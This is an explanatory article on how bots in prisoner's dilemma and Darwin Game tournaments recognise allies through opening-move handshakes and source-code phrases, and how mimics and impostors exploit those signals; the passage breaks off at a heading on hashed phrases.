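# How verification phrases between cooperating bots are faked and exploited

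## Bot tournaments and why programs look for allies

In a bot tournament, people write small programs, or bots, that play a game against one another. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the format well known around 1980, when he used it to study how cooperation can benefit players who care only about their own score. Most bots choose their moves based on how the opponent has played so far. Some cooperate only with opponents that show a particular feature, such as an opening sequence of moves or a phrase in their code, and a rival who learns of the feature can copy it.

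Entrants in *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, a contest on the prediction-market site Manifold, wrote programs that could read their opponents' text. Each program set a variable r to 1 to cooperate or to 0 to defect. The tenth entry cooperated with any opponent whose text contained "r = 1" and defected against the rest, presumably because its author expected a program with that text to cooperate. The seventeenth entry opens with "r = 1;" but its next statement sets r again by a different rule, under which it defects against all but one of the first fourteen entries. The opening statement has no effect on how the program plays, but it passes the tenth entry's test, so when the two met, the tenth entry cooperated in every game and scored nothing. The seventeenth entry's author may not have had that test in mind.

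A recognition signal is a feature that one bot uses to decide that another is an ally. A mimic is a bot that passes the check for this signal but doesn't behave as the check's author intended. A clique is a group of bots that cooperate with each other and treat all other bots worse. Its members are the bots that keep its agreement, and any bot that doesn't carry its signal is an outsider.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the evolutionary tournament

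The game behind most of these contests is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this shape in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The traditional payoffs, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, also use, are 5, 3, 1 and 0 (own score first):

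| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the opponent does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game changes how much a bot gains by defecting, because its opponent can retaliate on later turns. The best-known strategy that does this is tit for tat, which cooperates on the first turn and then copies the opponent's last move. Over ten turns, two tit-for-tat bots score 30 each. A bot that always defects against tit for tat scores 5 on the first turn and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A bot that knew the tenth turn was the last could cooperate nine times, then defect and score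 32, so organisers have good reason to conceal the length of a match.

A strategy's success depends heavily on which other strategies are entered. Tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments, but it came tenth of 42 in the contest on Manifold, where the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a tournament that the maintainers of a strategy library ran among all of its more than 250 strategies to see how far Axelrod's conclusions generalise.

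In a round-robin tournament, every bot meets every other and the highest total score wins. Pence and Buchak, whose program *Oyun* runs such contests in classrooms, define an evolutionary tournament as one where the scores in one generation directly determine each strategy's contribution to the population in the next. Suppose two bots start with 100 copies each and the first scores 10 per cent more than the second. If the pool stays at 200, the next generation has about 105 copies of the first and 95 of the second. If the advantage stayed at 10 per cent for ten generations, the first bot would hold about 72 per cent of the pool. The advantage rarely stays constant, because each change in the population changes which opponents every bot meets, and a bot that scores well by exploiting weak opponents may run out of them.

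### The Darwin Game

The Darwin Game is an evolutionary tournament that a college class on rational choice played in 2001. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the students, later reconstructed his preparations in *The Darwin Pregame*. LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, hosted a second run, and *The Darwin Game* (lsusr, 2020) sets out its rules.

Each player starts with 100 copies of one program, and the organiser pairs copies at random. On each turn, both bots simultaneously name a whole number from 0 to 5. If the two numbers add up to 5 or less, each bot scores its own number; otherwise, both score nothing. A pairing is the series of turns between two copies, and a round is one set of pairings across the whole pool. After each round, each program's share of all the points becomes its share of the pool.

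When one bot plays 2 and the other plays 3, they score 2 and 3, which uses all 5 points on offer. Two bots that both play 3 have asked for 6 and get nothing, while two that both play 2 leave one point unclaimed. Bots therefore usually cooperate by alternating, so that each plays 3 on the turns when its opponent plays 2. Each then averages 2.5 points a turn, or 250 over 100 turns, which is the most an even split can give.

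lsusr called this a variation on the prisoner's dilemma, but a commenter objected that it is really the Nash bargaining game, in which two players claim shares of a fixed sum and lose everything if the claims exceed it. lsusr accepted the point and said that the more familiar name was a convenience. The difference matters for what follows. In the prisoner's dilemma defection is the best reply to anything. In the Darwin Game the best reply to a steady 3 is 2, since 2 points are better than none, and so a bot that insists on 3 can profit from any opponent willing to settle for less. An opponent that refuses to settle has to give up its own points to do so.

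### What a bot gains from knowing its allies

Even two bots that both want to alternate have to settle which of them plays 3 first. If they run the same code and cannot tell themselves apart, they have to choose at random until their choices differ. Let each play 2 with probability p and 3 otherwise. On a given turn they both play 2 with probability p², which wastes one point, and both play 3 with probability (1 − p)², which wastes five. Their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected waste before they fall into step is then

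(p² + 5(1 − p)²) / 2p(1 − p).

At even odds the two bots lose 3 points between them. The smallest possible loss is √5, about 2.24 points, at p ≈ 0.69. That is less than half a per cent of the 500 points available in 100 turns, and nobody would notice it in the early rounds, when some entries play nonsense. Late in the game the survivors mostly cooperate with one another, and little else separates them. An edge of 0.45 per cent that held for 200 rounds would multiply the ratio between two bots' numbers by about 2.4. Bots that can identify each other before the first turn can follow an agreed rule for who takes the first 3 and lose no points. Vanilla_cabs, who recruited players for a clique of clones in 2020, gave this as one reason to join.

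The larger gain comes from treating outsiders worse. Suppose the members of a clique alternate 2 and 3 among themselves and play 3 on every turn against everyone else. Their score then depends on how the outsiders respond, and Mowshowitz had names for the main possibilities. A FoldBot gives way and plays 2. An EquityBot lets itself be outscored but makes sure the attacker does worse than it would have by cooperating. A DefenseBot does not let itself be outscored at all. Mowshowitz's own entry was an EquityBot, which kept alternating 2 and 3 against an opponent that played only 3s, at least for a good while. The table gives the scores over 100 turns, excluding the first few. The last column assumes that all the outsiders respond the same way and alternate perfectly among themselves.

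| Outsider's response to a steady 3 | Outsider scores | Member scores | Clique outscores outsiders if its share of the pool is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 (FoldBot) | 200 | 300 | any size |
| Alternates 2 and 3 (EquityBot) | 100 | 150 | above 40% |
| Always 3 (DefenseBot) | 0 | 0 | above 50% |

The bottom row is the easiest to check. Neither side scores anything against the other, and each earns 2.5 points a turn against its own kind, so the larger side scores more because it meets its own kind more often. A small clique therefore loses to outsiders that refuse to give way. If the outsiders give way, a clique of any size comes out ahead. Each outsider earns more by giving way than by refusing, but each one that does so helps the clique grow.

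Real pools contain a mix of bots, and a small change in the mix can decide whether a clique wins. A commenter on *The Darwin Pregame* simulated a pool with a clique, some cooperators that gave way to it and some that refused. With 28 per cent in the clique, 31 per cent that gave way and 41 per cent that refused, the clique eliminated everyone else. When the commenter moved one percentage point from those that gave way to those that refused, the clique died out. The model was simplified, and the commenter warned that the actual result would depend on details of the bots and on who else had entered. Still, the simulation explains why a player who wants to form a clique puts so much effort into recruiting. Vanilla_cabs, for example, promised to call off the 2020 clique if it had five members or fewer.

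Points won early also help a program win more points later. A program with more copies in the pool meets itself more often, and if it cooperates well with itself, those are its best pairings. Suppose a bot averages 2.5 points a turn against its own copies and 2.4 against everyone else. With a tenth of the pool it averages 2.41 overall; with half the pool, 2.45. Mowshowitz described this as snowballing and built his plan around it. The effect weakens once every survivor cooperates with every other, because meeting a stranger is then nearly as good as meeting a copy. Multicore, a 2020 contestant who had counted on an early lead, conceded this before the game began, after another player's trial run ended with three bots sharing the pool about equally. In the actual game, Multicore's bot took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and was the only one left at round 1208, according to lsusr's conclusion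 to *The Darwin Game*. That is one run, and the bot had other advantages besides an early lead.

Organisers know that allies are valuable and often write rules about them. *Prisoner's Dilemma with visible source code*, an earlier contest on LessWrong, barred anyone from contributing to more than one entry. According to the discussion there, the contest would otherwise come down to who could submit the most copies of a program that cooperates only with itself. The contest on Manifold allowed three entries per person, and some people used theirs for "shills", bots that cooperated only with chosen opponents. Multicore, who also won that contest, attributed most of the difference between the top few scores to shills, though removing those points would not have changed the order of the top five.

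### Moves, text and predicted behaviour

A bot can look for allies by examining its opponent's moves, reading its opponent's program, or predicting what that program will do. If source code is hidden, only the moves are available, so bots have to recognize each other by a handshake, a fixed sequence of opening moves. A handshake uses up turns, and anyone who knows the sequence can imitate it, because the first few moves don't have to commit a bot to anything afterwards.

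Programs that can read each other's source code can check for an ally before the first turn. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner define an open-source game as one in which each player submits a program that receives the opponent's source code as input and returns an action. Cooperation can then hold even in a one-turn prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players submit the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each player scores 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched scores at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

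The agreement depends on the two texts matching exactly, which is too strict for players who want to write parts of their own program. A commenter on the earlier LessWrong contest proposed comparing only the first 117 characters, on the grounds that the rest did not matter. However, the remaining code does matter if it can run when the players have agreed to cooperate.

Matching text, whether a phrase or a whole program, is a label check, which tests a feature that need not affect how the opponent plays. A behaviour check tests how the opponent will play, for instance by running its code and looking at the output. Behaviour checks are harder to write, and some opponents contain code designed to trap them. Access to the opponent's source code does not guarantee an advantage either. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of 21 entries in a contest on LessWrong did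 not use the opponent's code and played at random.

The visibility of source code was the biggest change that lsusr made between the two Darwin Games, though several others also affected how players could use recognition signals:

| | 2001, classroom | 2020, LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's source code | Hidden | Visible through a function call |
| Current round | Unknown to the bot | Known to the bot |
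| Pairings against own copies | Played out like any other | Automatic 2.5 points a turn for each copy |
| Turns in a pairing | Large but unknown number (102 in practice) | Unknown number from 100 to 1,000 |
| Number of rounds | 200 | Until the pool reached a stable state |
| Coordination between players | A group organised through the class mailing list | Open to anyone whose forum account predated the announcement |

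People complained that the free points against one's own copies made the game less interesting. lsusr gave two reasons for them. One was a promise to write bots for non-programmers, which without the free points might have meant coding any number of home-made recognition schemes. The other was a belief that good game design rewards early aggression. Because of the free points, a player in 2020 needed a signal only to find other people's bots. Bots also knew the round number, so players could agree to cooperate until a set round and fight afterwards, as the clique of clones did. The students of 2001 had none of these aids. Those who formed a clique agreed on three opening moves, and three of them, including the organiser, broke the agreement.

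## Recognition by opening moves

The 2001 clique used the signal 2-0-2. Each member opened every pairing with those three numbers, whatever its opponent did, and compared them with the opponent's first three moves. If they matched, the member used a random procedure to settle which bot took the first 3, then cooperated for the rest of the pairing. Otherwise, it played 3 on every remaining turn.

A signal is useful only if bots outside the group seldom produce it by accident. A bot that picked each number from 0 to 5 at random would open 2-0-2 once in 216 pairings. A sensible entry had little reason to play anything except 2 and 3, and a bot that played only those two numbers would never match because the signal includes a 0. If the students had agreed on 2-3-2, a bot that chose between 2 and 3 by coin toss would have passed one time in eight.

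### The price of a signal

The 0 also reduced the points that members earned from each other. When two members meet, each scores 2, 0 and 2, a total of 4 points, in three turns that could have brought 7.5. The loss of 3.5 points is about 1.4 per cent of the 255 that each could earn in a 102-turn pairing. According to *The Darwin Pregame*, Mowshowitz considered giving his own bot a signal but decided against it because he saw no point in delaying cooperation to send one.

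Mowshowitz later argued that 2-5-2 would have been better than 2-0-2. Members would still have scored nothing against each other on the second turn, but an outsider that played 2 or 3 against the 5 would have scored nothing either. A reader preferred 2-1-2, which gives members a point on the second turn, and Mowshowitz agreed that it would also have been an improvement. He supposed that the students wanted a sequence nobody else would use and didn't worry much about the points.

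Another reader suggested that a bot choose at random between two permitted numbers, so that one move could both identify it and help settle who goes first. If each member played either 0 or 5 on the second turn, their choices would differ half the time. They would then use all 5 points and know which of them should take the first 3.

| Signal | Each member's score over three turns when two members meet | Outsider's score on the second turn if it plays 2 or 3 |
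|---|---|---|
| 2-0-2 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 2-1-2 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| 2-5-2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, then 0 or 5 at random, then 2 | 5.25 on average | 2 or 3 half the time, otherwise 0 |

### The betrayal of 2001

Mowshowitz published his account in 2017 and described its numbers as his best recollections. About 30 programs entered. The student who had organised the clique, whom Mowshowitz calls David, and two of his recruits each submitted a mimic. These bots sent the signal and cooperated with members, but also cooperated with everybody else.

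After one round, the three mimics had grown from 100 copies to about 130 each, Mowshowitz and one other player had about 109, and the loyal members had about 98. The rest did poorly, especially a bot that played only 3s.

These figures are more consistent than one might expect of sixteen-year-old memories. If Mowshowitz's bot scored as well as a mimic against everyone except the loyal members, from whom it got 1 point a turn instead of 2.5, then its finish with 109 copies to the mimics' 130 implies that loyal members made up about 27 per cent of the pool, or eight entries out of 30. If the other outsiders gave way about as much as his bot did, each loyal member should have ended the round with about 97 copies, close to the 98 he remembered.

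On the same assumptions, the 2-5-2 signal would have changed little. Outsiders would have scored two or three fewer points in a little over a third of their pairings, and the loyal members would have finished the round with about 98.3 copies instead of 98. Mowshowitz's suggestion that the better signal might have saved the clique therefore seems too hopeful. Two more loyal entries would have lifted the members past 100 copies, which agrees with his estimate that the clique was one or two members short of what it needed.

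The members' authors soon worked out from the scoreboard what had happened, and they were furious on the message board. Their bots could not respond, because bots kept no memory of earlier pairings. Even a bot with a memory would have recorded no violation by a mimic, since the mimic kept the agreement whenever it played a member and broke it only with outsiders.

The loyal members died out, slowly at first and then faster, and soon only the three mimics and Mowshowitz's bot were left in the pool. He thought he had won, because the mimics still used three turns on 2-0-2 in every pairing, and a 1.4 per cent advantage held for 100 rounds would multiply the ratio between two bots' numbers by four. But his bot was slowly losing ground when the game ended after round 200. He never saw the other programs, so he could only guess that the cause was a bug or some small exploitation in the early turns.

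At a class party afterwards, Mowshowitz tried without success to persuade the others that they should have seen the betrayal coming. His reasoning is hard to fault. A mimic gets cooperation from both the clique and the outsiders, while loyal members lose points by attacking outsiders, so anyone who wants to win would rather submit a mimic. A reader of *The Darwin Pregame* proposed much the same plan before Mowshowitz had posted the results, and added that members would find it hard to punish such a bot without losing their ability to cooperate with one another. Mowshowitz learned of the agreement only after the first round, and the reader came to it sixteen years later, but their argument doesn't depend on any information that the students lacked.

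Whether the betrayal helped David is less clear. Mowshowitz thought that if all three mimics had been loyal, the clique would have grown from the first round and wiped out everyone else. That would have eliminated Mowshowitz, who was second to David in the contest for the class's overall prize. Instead, David came last of the four survivors and Mowshowitz won the prize.

### The Southampton entry

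A team at the University of Southampton built a more elaborate handshake for a 2004 competition that marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's tournaments. The organisers let entrants submit more than one program, and in one league they added noise, a small chance that a bot's move would be reversed. The rules allowed no outside communication (Lewis, 2004, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*), so the programs had to recognise one another by their moves.

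Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe a team made up of one leader and ordinary members. The leader and the members open with different codes of cooperations and defections. Members cooperate with each other and defect against strangers. When a member recognises the leader, it cooperates on every turn while the leader defects, so the leader gets 5 points a turn and the member gets none. Against strangers, the leader cooperates twice and then plays tit for tat.

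A longer code lets fewer strangers pass but leaves fewer turns to help the leader. With two codes of L moves in use, an opponent that plays at random matches one of them with probability 2/2ᴸ. Noise makes recognition less reliable, because both teammates must play their codes correctly. If each move goes wrong with probability γ, they recognise each other with probability (1 − γ)²ᴸ. With seven moves and an error rate of one in ten, a random stranger passes 1.6 per cent of the time, but teammates recognise each other only 23 per cent of the time.

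Rogers and colleagues tested codes of one to sixteen moves by entering teams of two to five programs against 18 standard strategies, with 200 turns in each pairing. They compared the team leader's score with that of an ordinary tit-for-tat bot. The leader did best with a code of about seven moves when there was no noise, and with a code of three moves when there was.

They then used error-correcting codes from information theory. A Hamming code turns a four-move code word into a seven-move message with enough redundancy to correct one wrong move. This tolerance also makes it easier for strangers to pass as team members, because each code word now matches eight of the 128 possible openings (the exact message and the seven that differ from it by one move), while a plain seven-move code would match only one. A longer code, named BCH after its inventors, encodes five moves as fifteen and can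 correct up to three errors. The table gives the results for a team of five programs at an error rate of one in ten.

| Code | Opening moves | Random stranger passes | Teammates recognise each other | Leader's score relative to tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 25% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Hamming, one block | 7 | 12.5% | 72% | 1.18 |
| Hamming, two blocks | 14 | 0.8% | 53% | 1.16 |
| BCH | 15 | 6% | 89% | 1.22 |

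The fifteen-move code did best even though it takes the most turns. If the moves in the two codes are random, a leader averages 2.25 points a turn against a member during the opening and 5 afterwards. The leader therefore loses about 41 of a possible 1,000 points over the fifteen turns, but better recognition more than made up for the loss.

For the 2004 competition the team entered 112 programs, in four groups of 28, and used the seven-move Hamming code. Rogers and colleagues report that their winner scored 13 per cent more than the best competing program. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by the rival entrants Slany and Kienreich, includes a table for the league without noise. In that table, Southampton programs hold the first three places, with 117,057 points for the winner and 100,611 for the best outsider. Grossman's *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*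 (2004) reports that many of the other Southampton programs sacrificed their own scores and finished at the bottom of the table.

Self-sacrifice does not always ruin a program's score when there is noise. An accidental defection can make two tit-for-tat bots retaliate against each other, but two Southampton members that have recognised each other keep cooperating. In the team's own tests with five programs and noise, the members averaged about 2.29 points a turn and the best outsider averaged 2.22.

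The 2004 result is weak evidence for the quality of the handshake, because the Southampton programs made up just over half of the 223 entries. Nick Jennings, who led the team, told Grossman that about 20 would have been enough. Slany and Kienreich had tried to enter a team with more than 10,000 clones, but the organisers admitted only one clone. They estimated that another 100 would have put their team first.

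The 2005 rerun is a better test because the organisers capped each institution at 20 programs and many more entrants brought teams. In the league without noise, three different teams took three of the top four places. In the league with noise, Southampton switched to the fifteen-move code and won by 5 per cent, while the other teams did much worse than they had without noise.

The Southampton team also had to plan for rivals that might copy its codes. After an ordinary member recognised another, it kept checking the other program's moves and began to defect if that program stopped cooperating, with some allowance for noise. A false leader would have been harder to detect because leaders were meant to defect, so the team gave the leader a separate code. A rival might meet many ordinary members, but it would play the leader only once and so had little chance to learn the leader's code.

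These precautions worked only while the leader's code stayed secret. Anyone who had read the leader's program could have entered a bot that opened with the leader's code and then defected against every member, and the monitoring would have allowed it. The monitoring also would not have caught the mimics of 2001, which cooperated with members.

A bot can also set off an opponent's check without its author knowing that the check exists. Slany and Kienreich saw what may have been a case of this in a 2005 league that allowed each entrant only one program. Two of the weakest bots appeared to switch to steady cooperation against the winner and the runner-up, both written by Slany and Kienreich, while those two kept defecting. Slany and Kienreich at first suspected that someone had smuggled in a team, but later decided that this suspicion was most likely mistaken. Their two bots occasionally tried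 to repair broken cooperation, and those attempts seem to have triggered the switch. Tit for tat did not trigger it when playing against one of the same weak bots.

### PasswordBots

Multicore used a much simpler handshake in the Darwin Game of 2020. Two people who had no time to write a proper entry agreed to submit a PasswordBot to feed points to Multicore's main bot. A PasswordBot played 3 on the first two turns. If its opponent had played 2 both times, it played 2 for the rest of the pairing; otherwise it kept playing 3. The main bot had no stored password, but it simulated its possible moves a few turns ahead and could discover that opening with 2, 2 made a PasswordBot play 2 from then on. Over 100 turns, this earned the main bot 298 points, compared with 250 from an even split.

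The main bot would have scored far more, 494, if it had played 5 after the signal and the PasswordBot had played 0. When a reader asked about this in the comments on *The Darwin Game*, Multicore explained that the simulation considered only 2s and 3s because lsusr required bots to move quickly. A special rule for PasswordBots would have solved the problem, but Multicore had not thought of it. The reader also asked why PasswordBots did not look for a password in the opponent's source code. Multicore replied that the main bot simulated only very simple programs, as a precaution against malware, and a PasswordBot that read source code would not have been simple enough.

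The worst flaw was that Multicore uploaded the wrong version of the PasswordBots by mistake. They were meant to play tit for tat against everyone else, but this version played 3s, so it got nothing from opponents that did not give way. Two differently named PasswordBots would both have played 3 to the end and scored nothing. The low scores also hurt the main bot, because a PasswordBot with few copies left has few points to give away. After the game, Multicore checked the code and found that the main bot had simulated only the PasswordBots.

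The password was also easy to hit by accident, since 2 is one of the most common moves in the game. A bot that always played 2 would have passed but gained nothing, because it scores 2 a turn whether the PasswordBot plays 2 or 3. But any bot that opened 2, 2 and then switched to 3 would have collected the same 298 points as Multicore's bot, because the PasswordBot had no way to tell the two apart.

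A matching handshake is evidence that the opponent's author knew the sequence, but the evidence is weak when chance or a short search can produce the same moves. It does not show how the opponent will play afterwards. In 2001, some bots that opened with 2-0-2 went on to attack every outsider, while others cooperated with all outsiders.

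## Recognition by a phrase in the source code

When source code is visible, two authors can replace the handshake with a verification phrase, a string that one puts in a program for the other's program to find. The phrase usually sits in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. A stranger's program is far less likely to match a phrase by accident than to match a few opening moves. Two random strings of 20 keyboard characters would match less than once in 10³⁹ tries.

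According to a commenter on *The Darwin Game*, the winner of an earlier, private run of a similar game used a key string to recognise its own copies and played 3 against everyone else. The commenter did not say whether anyone tried to copy the string.

### The Neo and Morpheus bots

In the clearest example, from the 2020 game, the bots A Very Social Bot and a_comatose_squirrel searched each other's code for a line of film dialogue. Both belonged to the clique of clones that Vanilla_cabs organised. Members shared most of their code, and each ran a clone check, which compared the opponent's code with its own. They cooperated with each other until round 90. After that, a bot's play against other members depended on its payload, a section at the end of the program that each author could write freely. The payloads of these two bots set up an alliance between them inside the clique, and lsusr named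 this alliance Recursive Cabal.

| | A Very Social Bot | a_comatose_squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| Line it carries as a comment | "Neo: I know Kung Fu." | "Morpheus: Show me." |
| How it writes the phrase it searches for | "Morpheus:" + " Show me." | "Neo: I kno" + "w Kung Fu." |
| Play against its partner in round 150 | 5 on every turn | 0 on every turn |
| Play against its partner in other rounds from 90 on | Alternates 2 and 3 | Alternates 2 and 3 |
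| Play against other members from round 90 on | Gives way less and less, then insists on 3 | Gives way less and less, then insists on 3 |

On the first turn of a pairing, the payload saves the round number and fetches the opponent's source code. It then tests whether the opponent has passed the clone check and whether the partner's phrase appears anywhere in the opponent's code. If both are true, the bot treats the opponent as its partner for the rest of the pairing. One partner opens with 3 and the other with 2, then each copies the other's last move, except in round 150.

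If either test fails, the payload subtracts 90 from the round number, doubles the result, and runs the clique's standard routine for outsiders with that as the round number. The routine gives way less and less over its first 60 rounds and then not at all, so the two bots would have gradually turned on the other members between rounds 90 and 120.

Round 150 would have decided which partner won. If the two had been the only survivors, each with half the pool, the squirrel would have scored 250 over 100 turns against its own copies and nothing against A Very Social Bot, which would have scored 250 against its own copies and 500 against the squirrel. Their shares would have moved from 50–50 to 25–75 in that round and then stayed there, because the two would have gone back to cooperating evenly.

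Each program splits the phrase it searches for into two pieces. Python joins them when the program runs, so the program can search for the complete phrase without containing it in its own text. Without the split, A Very Social Bot would have contained both lines, one as its comment and the other in its search, and would have passed the test for either partner.

That would not have been a problem for the two original bots, since each only had to find the other's line, and copies of the same program got their points automatically. It could have been a problem if a third player had borrowed the code, because a program that searched for "Morpheus: Show me." as an unbroken string would itself contain the string, and A Very Social Bot would have mistaken it for the squirrel. The split also makes the alliance harder to trace, because a text search for the Morpheus line misses the bot that looks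 for it.

The clique's shared code uses the same trick on the name of the function that fetches the opponent's code. It assembles the name from nine fragments, presumably to get past programs that scanned for it. Vanilla_cabs mentioned that at least one member had asked for some basic obfuscation.

The additional requirement to pass the clone check was presumably meant to exclude outsiders who had come across the phrase. It was redundant, because the shared code ran the payload only against opponents that had already passed the check. It also gave little protection. Before the contest, a commenter on *The Darwin Game* predicted that readable source code would make cooperation enforceable, because a bot could check for both the right behaviour and a password. These two bots checked for both, but the clone check did not restrict the payload's contents, and the payload controlled how members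 played each other in round 150. The check did limit possible impostors to people who had obtained the clique's code.

### What an impostor could have taken

Another member who had found out about the Neo line and the plan for round 150 could have entered an ordinary clone whose payload contained the comment "Neo: I know Kung Fu." and an instruction to play 5 in round 150 against any program with the Morpheus line. The program would have passed the clone check because it would have been a genuine clone. In round 150 the squirrel would have found the line and played 0 on every turn. Over 100 turns the impostor would have scored 500 points, compared with 250 from an even split, and the squirrel would have scored nothing.

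This helps the impostor more when the squirrel is more common. If the squirrel made up a tenth of the pool and the impostor averaged 250 in its other pairings, the impostor's average would have risen to 275 and its numbers would have grown by 10 per cent in that one round.

The Neo line would also have helped from round 120, when the squirrel would have kept playing 3 against ordinary members. They could then have scored at most 200 by giving way, while a program with the line could have scored 250. A Very Social Bot would have treated an impostor that also carried the Morpheus line the same way, except in round 150, when it would have played 5 and left the impostor with nothing.

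An impostor would have had to cooperate in those other rounds, because the squirrel copied its partner's last move, and an opponent that played only 3s would soon have faced only 3s. In round 150, however, the squirrel gave its points away whatever the opponent did. It could not have identified the impostor by its moves, because the real partner was also going to play 5. Southampton's ordinary members had the same difficulty identifying a false leader.

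### Why the payloads never ran

lsusr came across the alliance while narrating a run in which the game engine had two bugs. In *The Mutant Game* (2020), lsusr noticed a change in the growth of A Very Social Bot around round 75, glanced through its payload and spotted the Neo comment. But the payload could not have caused the change, because it had not run. As an earlier instalment of *The Mutant Game* explains, the engine always gave bots 0 as the round number, so the clones' truce never ended.

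The payloads did not run in the other two tournaments either. In one, lsusr had disqualified the bot AbstractSpyTreeBot by mistake, and *The Darwin Game* lists both partners among the clones that died before the truce expired. The same thing happened in the official game.

| Run | Squirrel died in round | A Very Social Bot died in round | Why the payloads did not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AbstractSpyTreeBot | 52 | 57 | Both died before round 90 |
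| The Mutant Game | 127 | 203 | The engine always gave the round number as 0 |
| Official game | 46 | 47 | Both died before round 90 |

Taleuntum, another member of the clique, ran a private eight-bot trial that continued to round 160, but neither partner was in it. The alliance therefore has no recorded results, and the 500 points are inferred only from the code.

The Neo line may still have earned A Very Social Bot some points in the faulty run. To decide which of two clones opens with 3, the shared code compares the text of their payloads alphabetically, then combines the result with the difference in length and the round number. In the versions lsusr printed, the partners' payloads are equally long and first differ at the phrase, which begins with N in one and M in the other. One engine bug kept the round number at 0, so A Very Social Bot always opened with 3. The other bug gave each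 bot its own last move in place of its opponent's, so A Very Social Bot kept playing 3 and the squirrel kept playing 2, for 300 points against 200. With a working engine, the two bots would have opened with 3 in alternate rounds.

Nobody appears to have fooled a phrase-checker by deliberately planting a phrase in any recorded tournament. The Manifold contest comes close, since the seventeenth entry's opening statement passed the tenth entry's text check, but the seventeenth entry's author may not have intended that.

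Another near case is RaterBot, a 2020 entry that counted the 2s and 3s in its opponent's code to estimate how aggressive it was. The clones all followed the same rules before round 90, but their payloads contained different text. In *The Mutant Game*, lsusr suggested that RaterBot might be one reason some clones did better than others. If so, code that never ran changed how RaterBot played, although nobody had planted it for that purpose.

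### How a phrase becomes known

An author can reveal a phrase by publishing the program's code. AbstractSpyTreeBot's author posted its code on the forum more than a week before entries closed. *The Darwin Game* reports that a contestant called Measure then wrote a bot that sabotaged it. Measure had stayed out of the clique and never saw the clones' code, so the attack worked only on the public program. Copying a phrase from a published program would have taken much less effort than writing that attack.

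Vanilla_cabs considered publishing the clones' code but decided against it, partly because opponents could have adjusted their strategies. Multicore had planned to work from the public code without contacting the clique, but asked to join after hearing that the code would stay private, which was an unwelcome side effect of the decision.

Insiders are therefore the next risk. In *Explanation of my strategy and thought process in chronological order*, Taleuntum admits to lying about wanting to join, hoping to find a mistake in the code to exploit. Another member, philh, also planned a betrayal after seeing an early version. Counting Multicore, at least three of the ten people on the clique's final list planned to betray it at some point. Taleuntum and philh gave up when they couldn't find a way around the repaired clone check, and Multicore took more than eight hours to find one. A verification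 phrase would have been easier to get around, because an insider could have read it in the code and copied it.

The partners in Recursive Cabal shared their phrases with fewer people. lsusr, who had all the entries, later thanked Vanilla_cabs in the comments on *The Darwin Game* for keeping the inner alliance secret. Vanilla_cabs had mentioned receiving an offer that affected their payload, so they may have written one of the two bots. The partners were less careful in choosing the phrases, since both come from one exchange in *The Matrix* and anyone who knows the film can guess one line from the other.

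A phrase can spread through a shared template without anyone betraying the group. The clones' template included the placeholder "myUniqueWord" in the payload, which each player was supposed to replace with a personal word, but the Neo and Morpheus bots both kept it. A bot that looked for that word as a signal would have matched every member's bot that still contained it. In the earlier LessWrong contest with visible source code, a player posted a template for a clique in the public discussion. People who copy such a template also copy any phrase in it, even if they don't know its purpose.

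Even if none of this happens, every opponent that reads the carrier's code sees the phrase. Whether a rival can use it depends on when authors can change their programs.

### When exposure comes too late

In 2020, each player submitted one program, and entries closed on 18 October. A bot could find the Neo line in an opponent's code during a pairing, but it could not add the line to its own. Any later opponent that fetched the bot's code would still see the version its author had submitted. lsusr's rules also barred bots from saving information between rounds. *The Mutant Game* made the Neo line public in late November, before lsusr had announced the official result but more than five weeks after entries closed.

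A commenter on lsusr's conclusion to *The Darwin Game* suggested improving Multicore's PasswordBots by having them search the opponent's source code for a password. They would have played 0 against Multicore's main bot and cooperated with each other, while the main bot would have searched for their password and played 5. The main bot would have earned 500 points over 100 turns, compared with the 298 it got using a password made of moves. An opponent also could not have matched the password by accident. "Private keys are amazing things, as long as you can secure them", the commenter wrote, adding that other bots could not exploit the scheme unless programs could rewrite their own code between rounds.

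This is right about the 2020 contest, provided that nobody leaked the password before the deadline. But the comparison with private keys is misleading. The holder of a private key uses it to produce digital signatures that others can verify, without ever showing the key, whereas a bot can pass a phrase check only by showing the phrase. The phrase is secret until the first pairing, and after that the closed entry list protects it. lsusr published the code of all the bots at the end, so a password from this contest would have been useless in the next one.

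The exception the commenter mentioned may have been plausible. A reader in the same discussion pointed out that the rules prohibited hacking an opponent's file but not one's own, and proposed a bot that would replace its own code with a clone's after the first 10 or 20 rounds. This would have worked only if the engine reloaded each file between rounds. A bot that copied an opponent's phrase into its own file would have broken the rule against saving information, but a bot that switched at a fixed round to text its author had written in advance might not have broken it.

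If players can resubmit their programs after each round or season, a phrase may be safe only the first time it is used. Suppose 50 rivals can read the code of the programs they met, and each has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the phrase. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. That rival can enter an impostor in the next season. Rivals can also copy all the comments from a program that seems to get unusual help, without knowing which line matters.

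### Hashed and changing phrases

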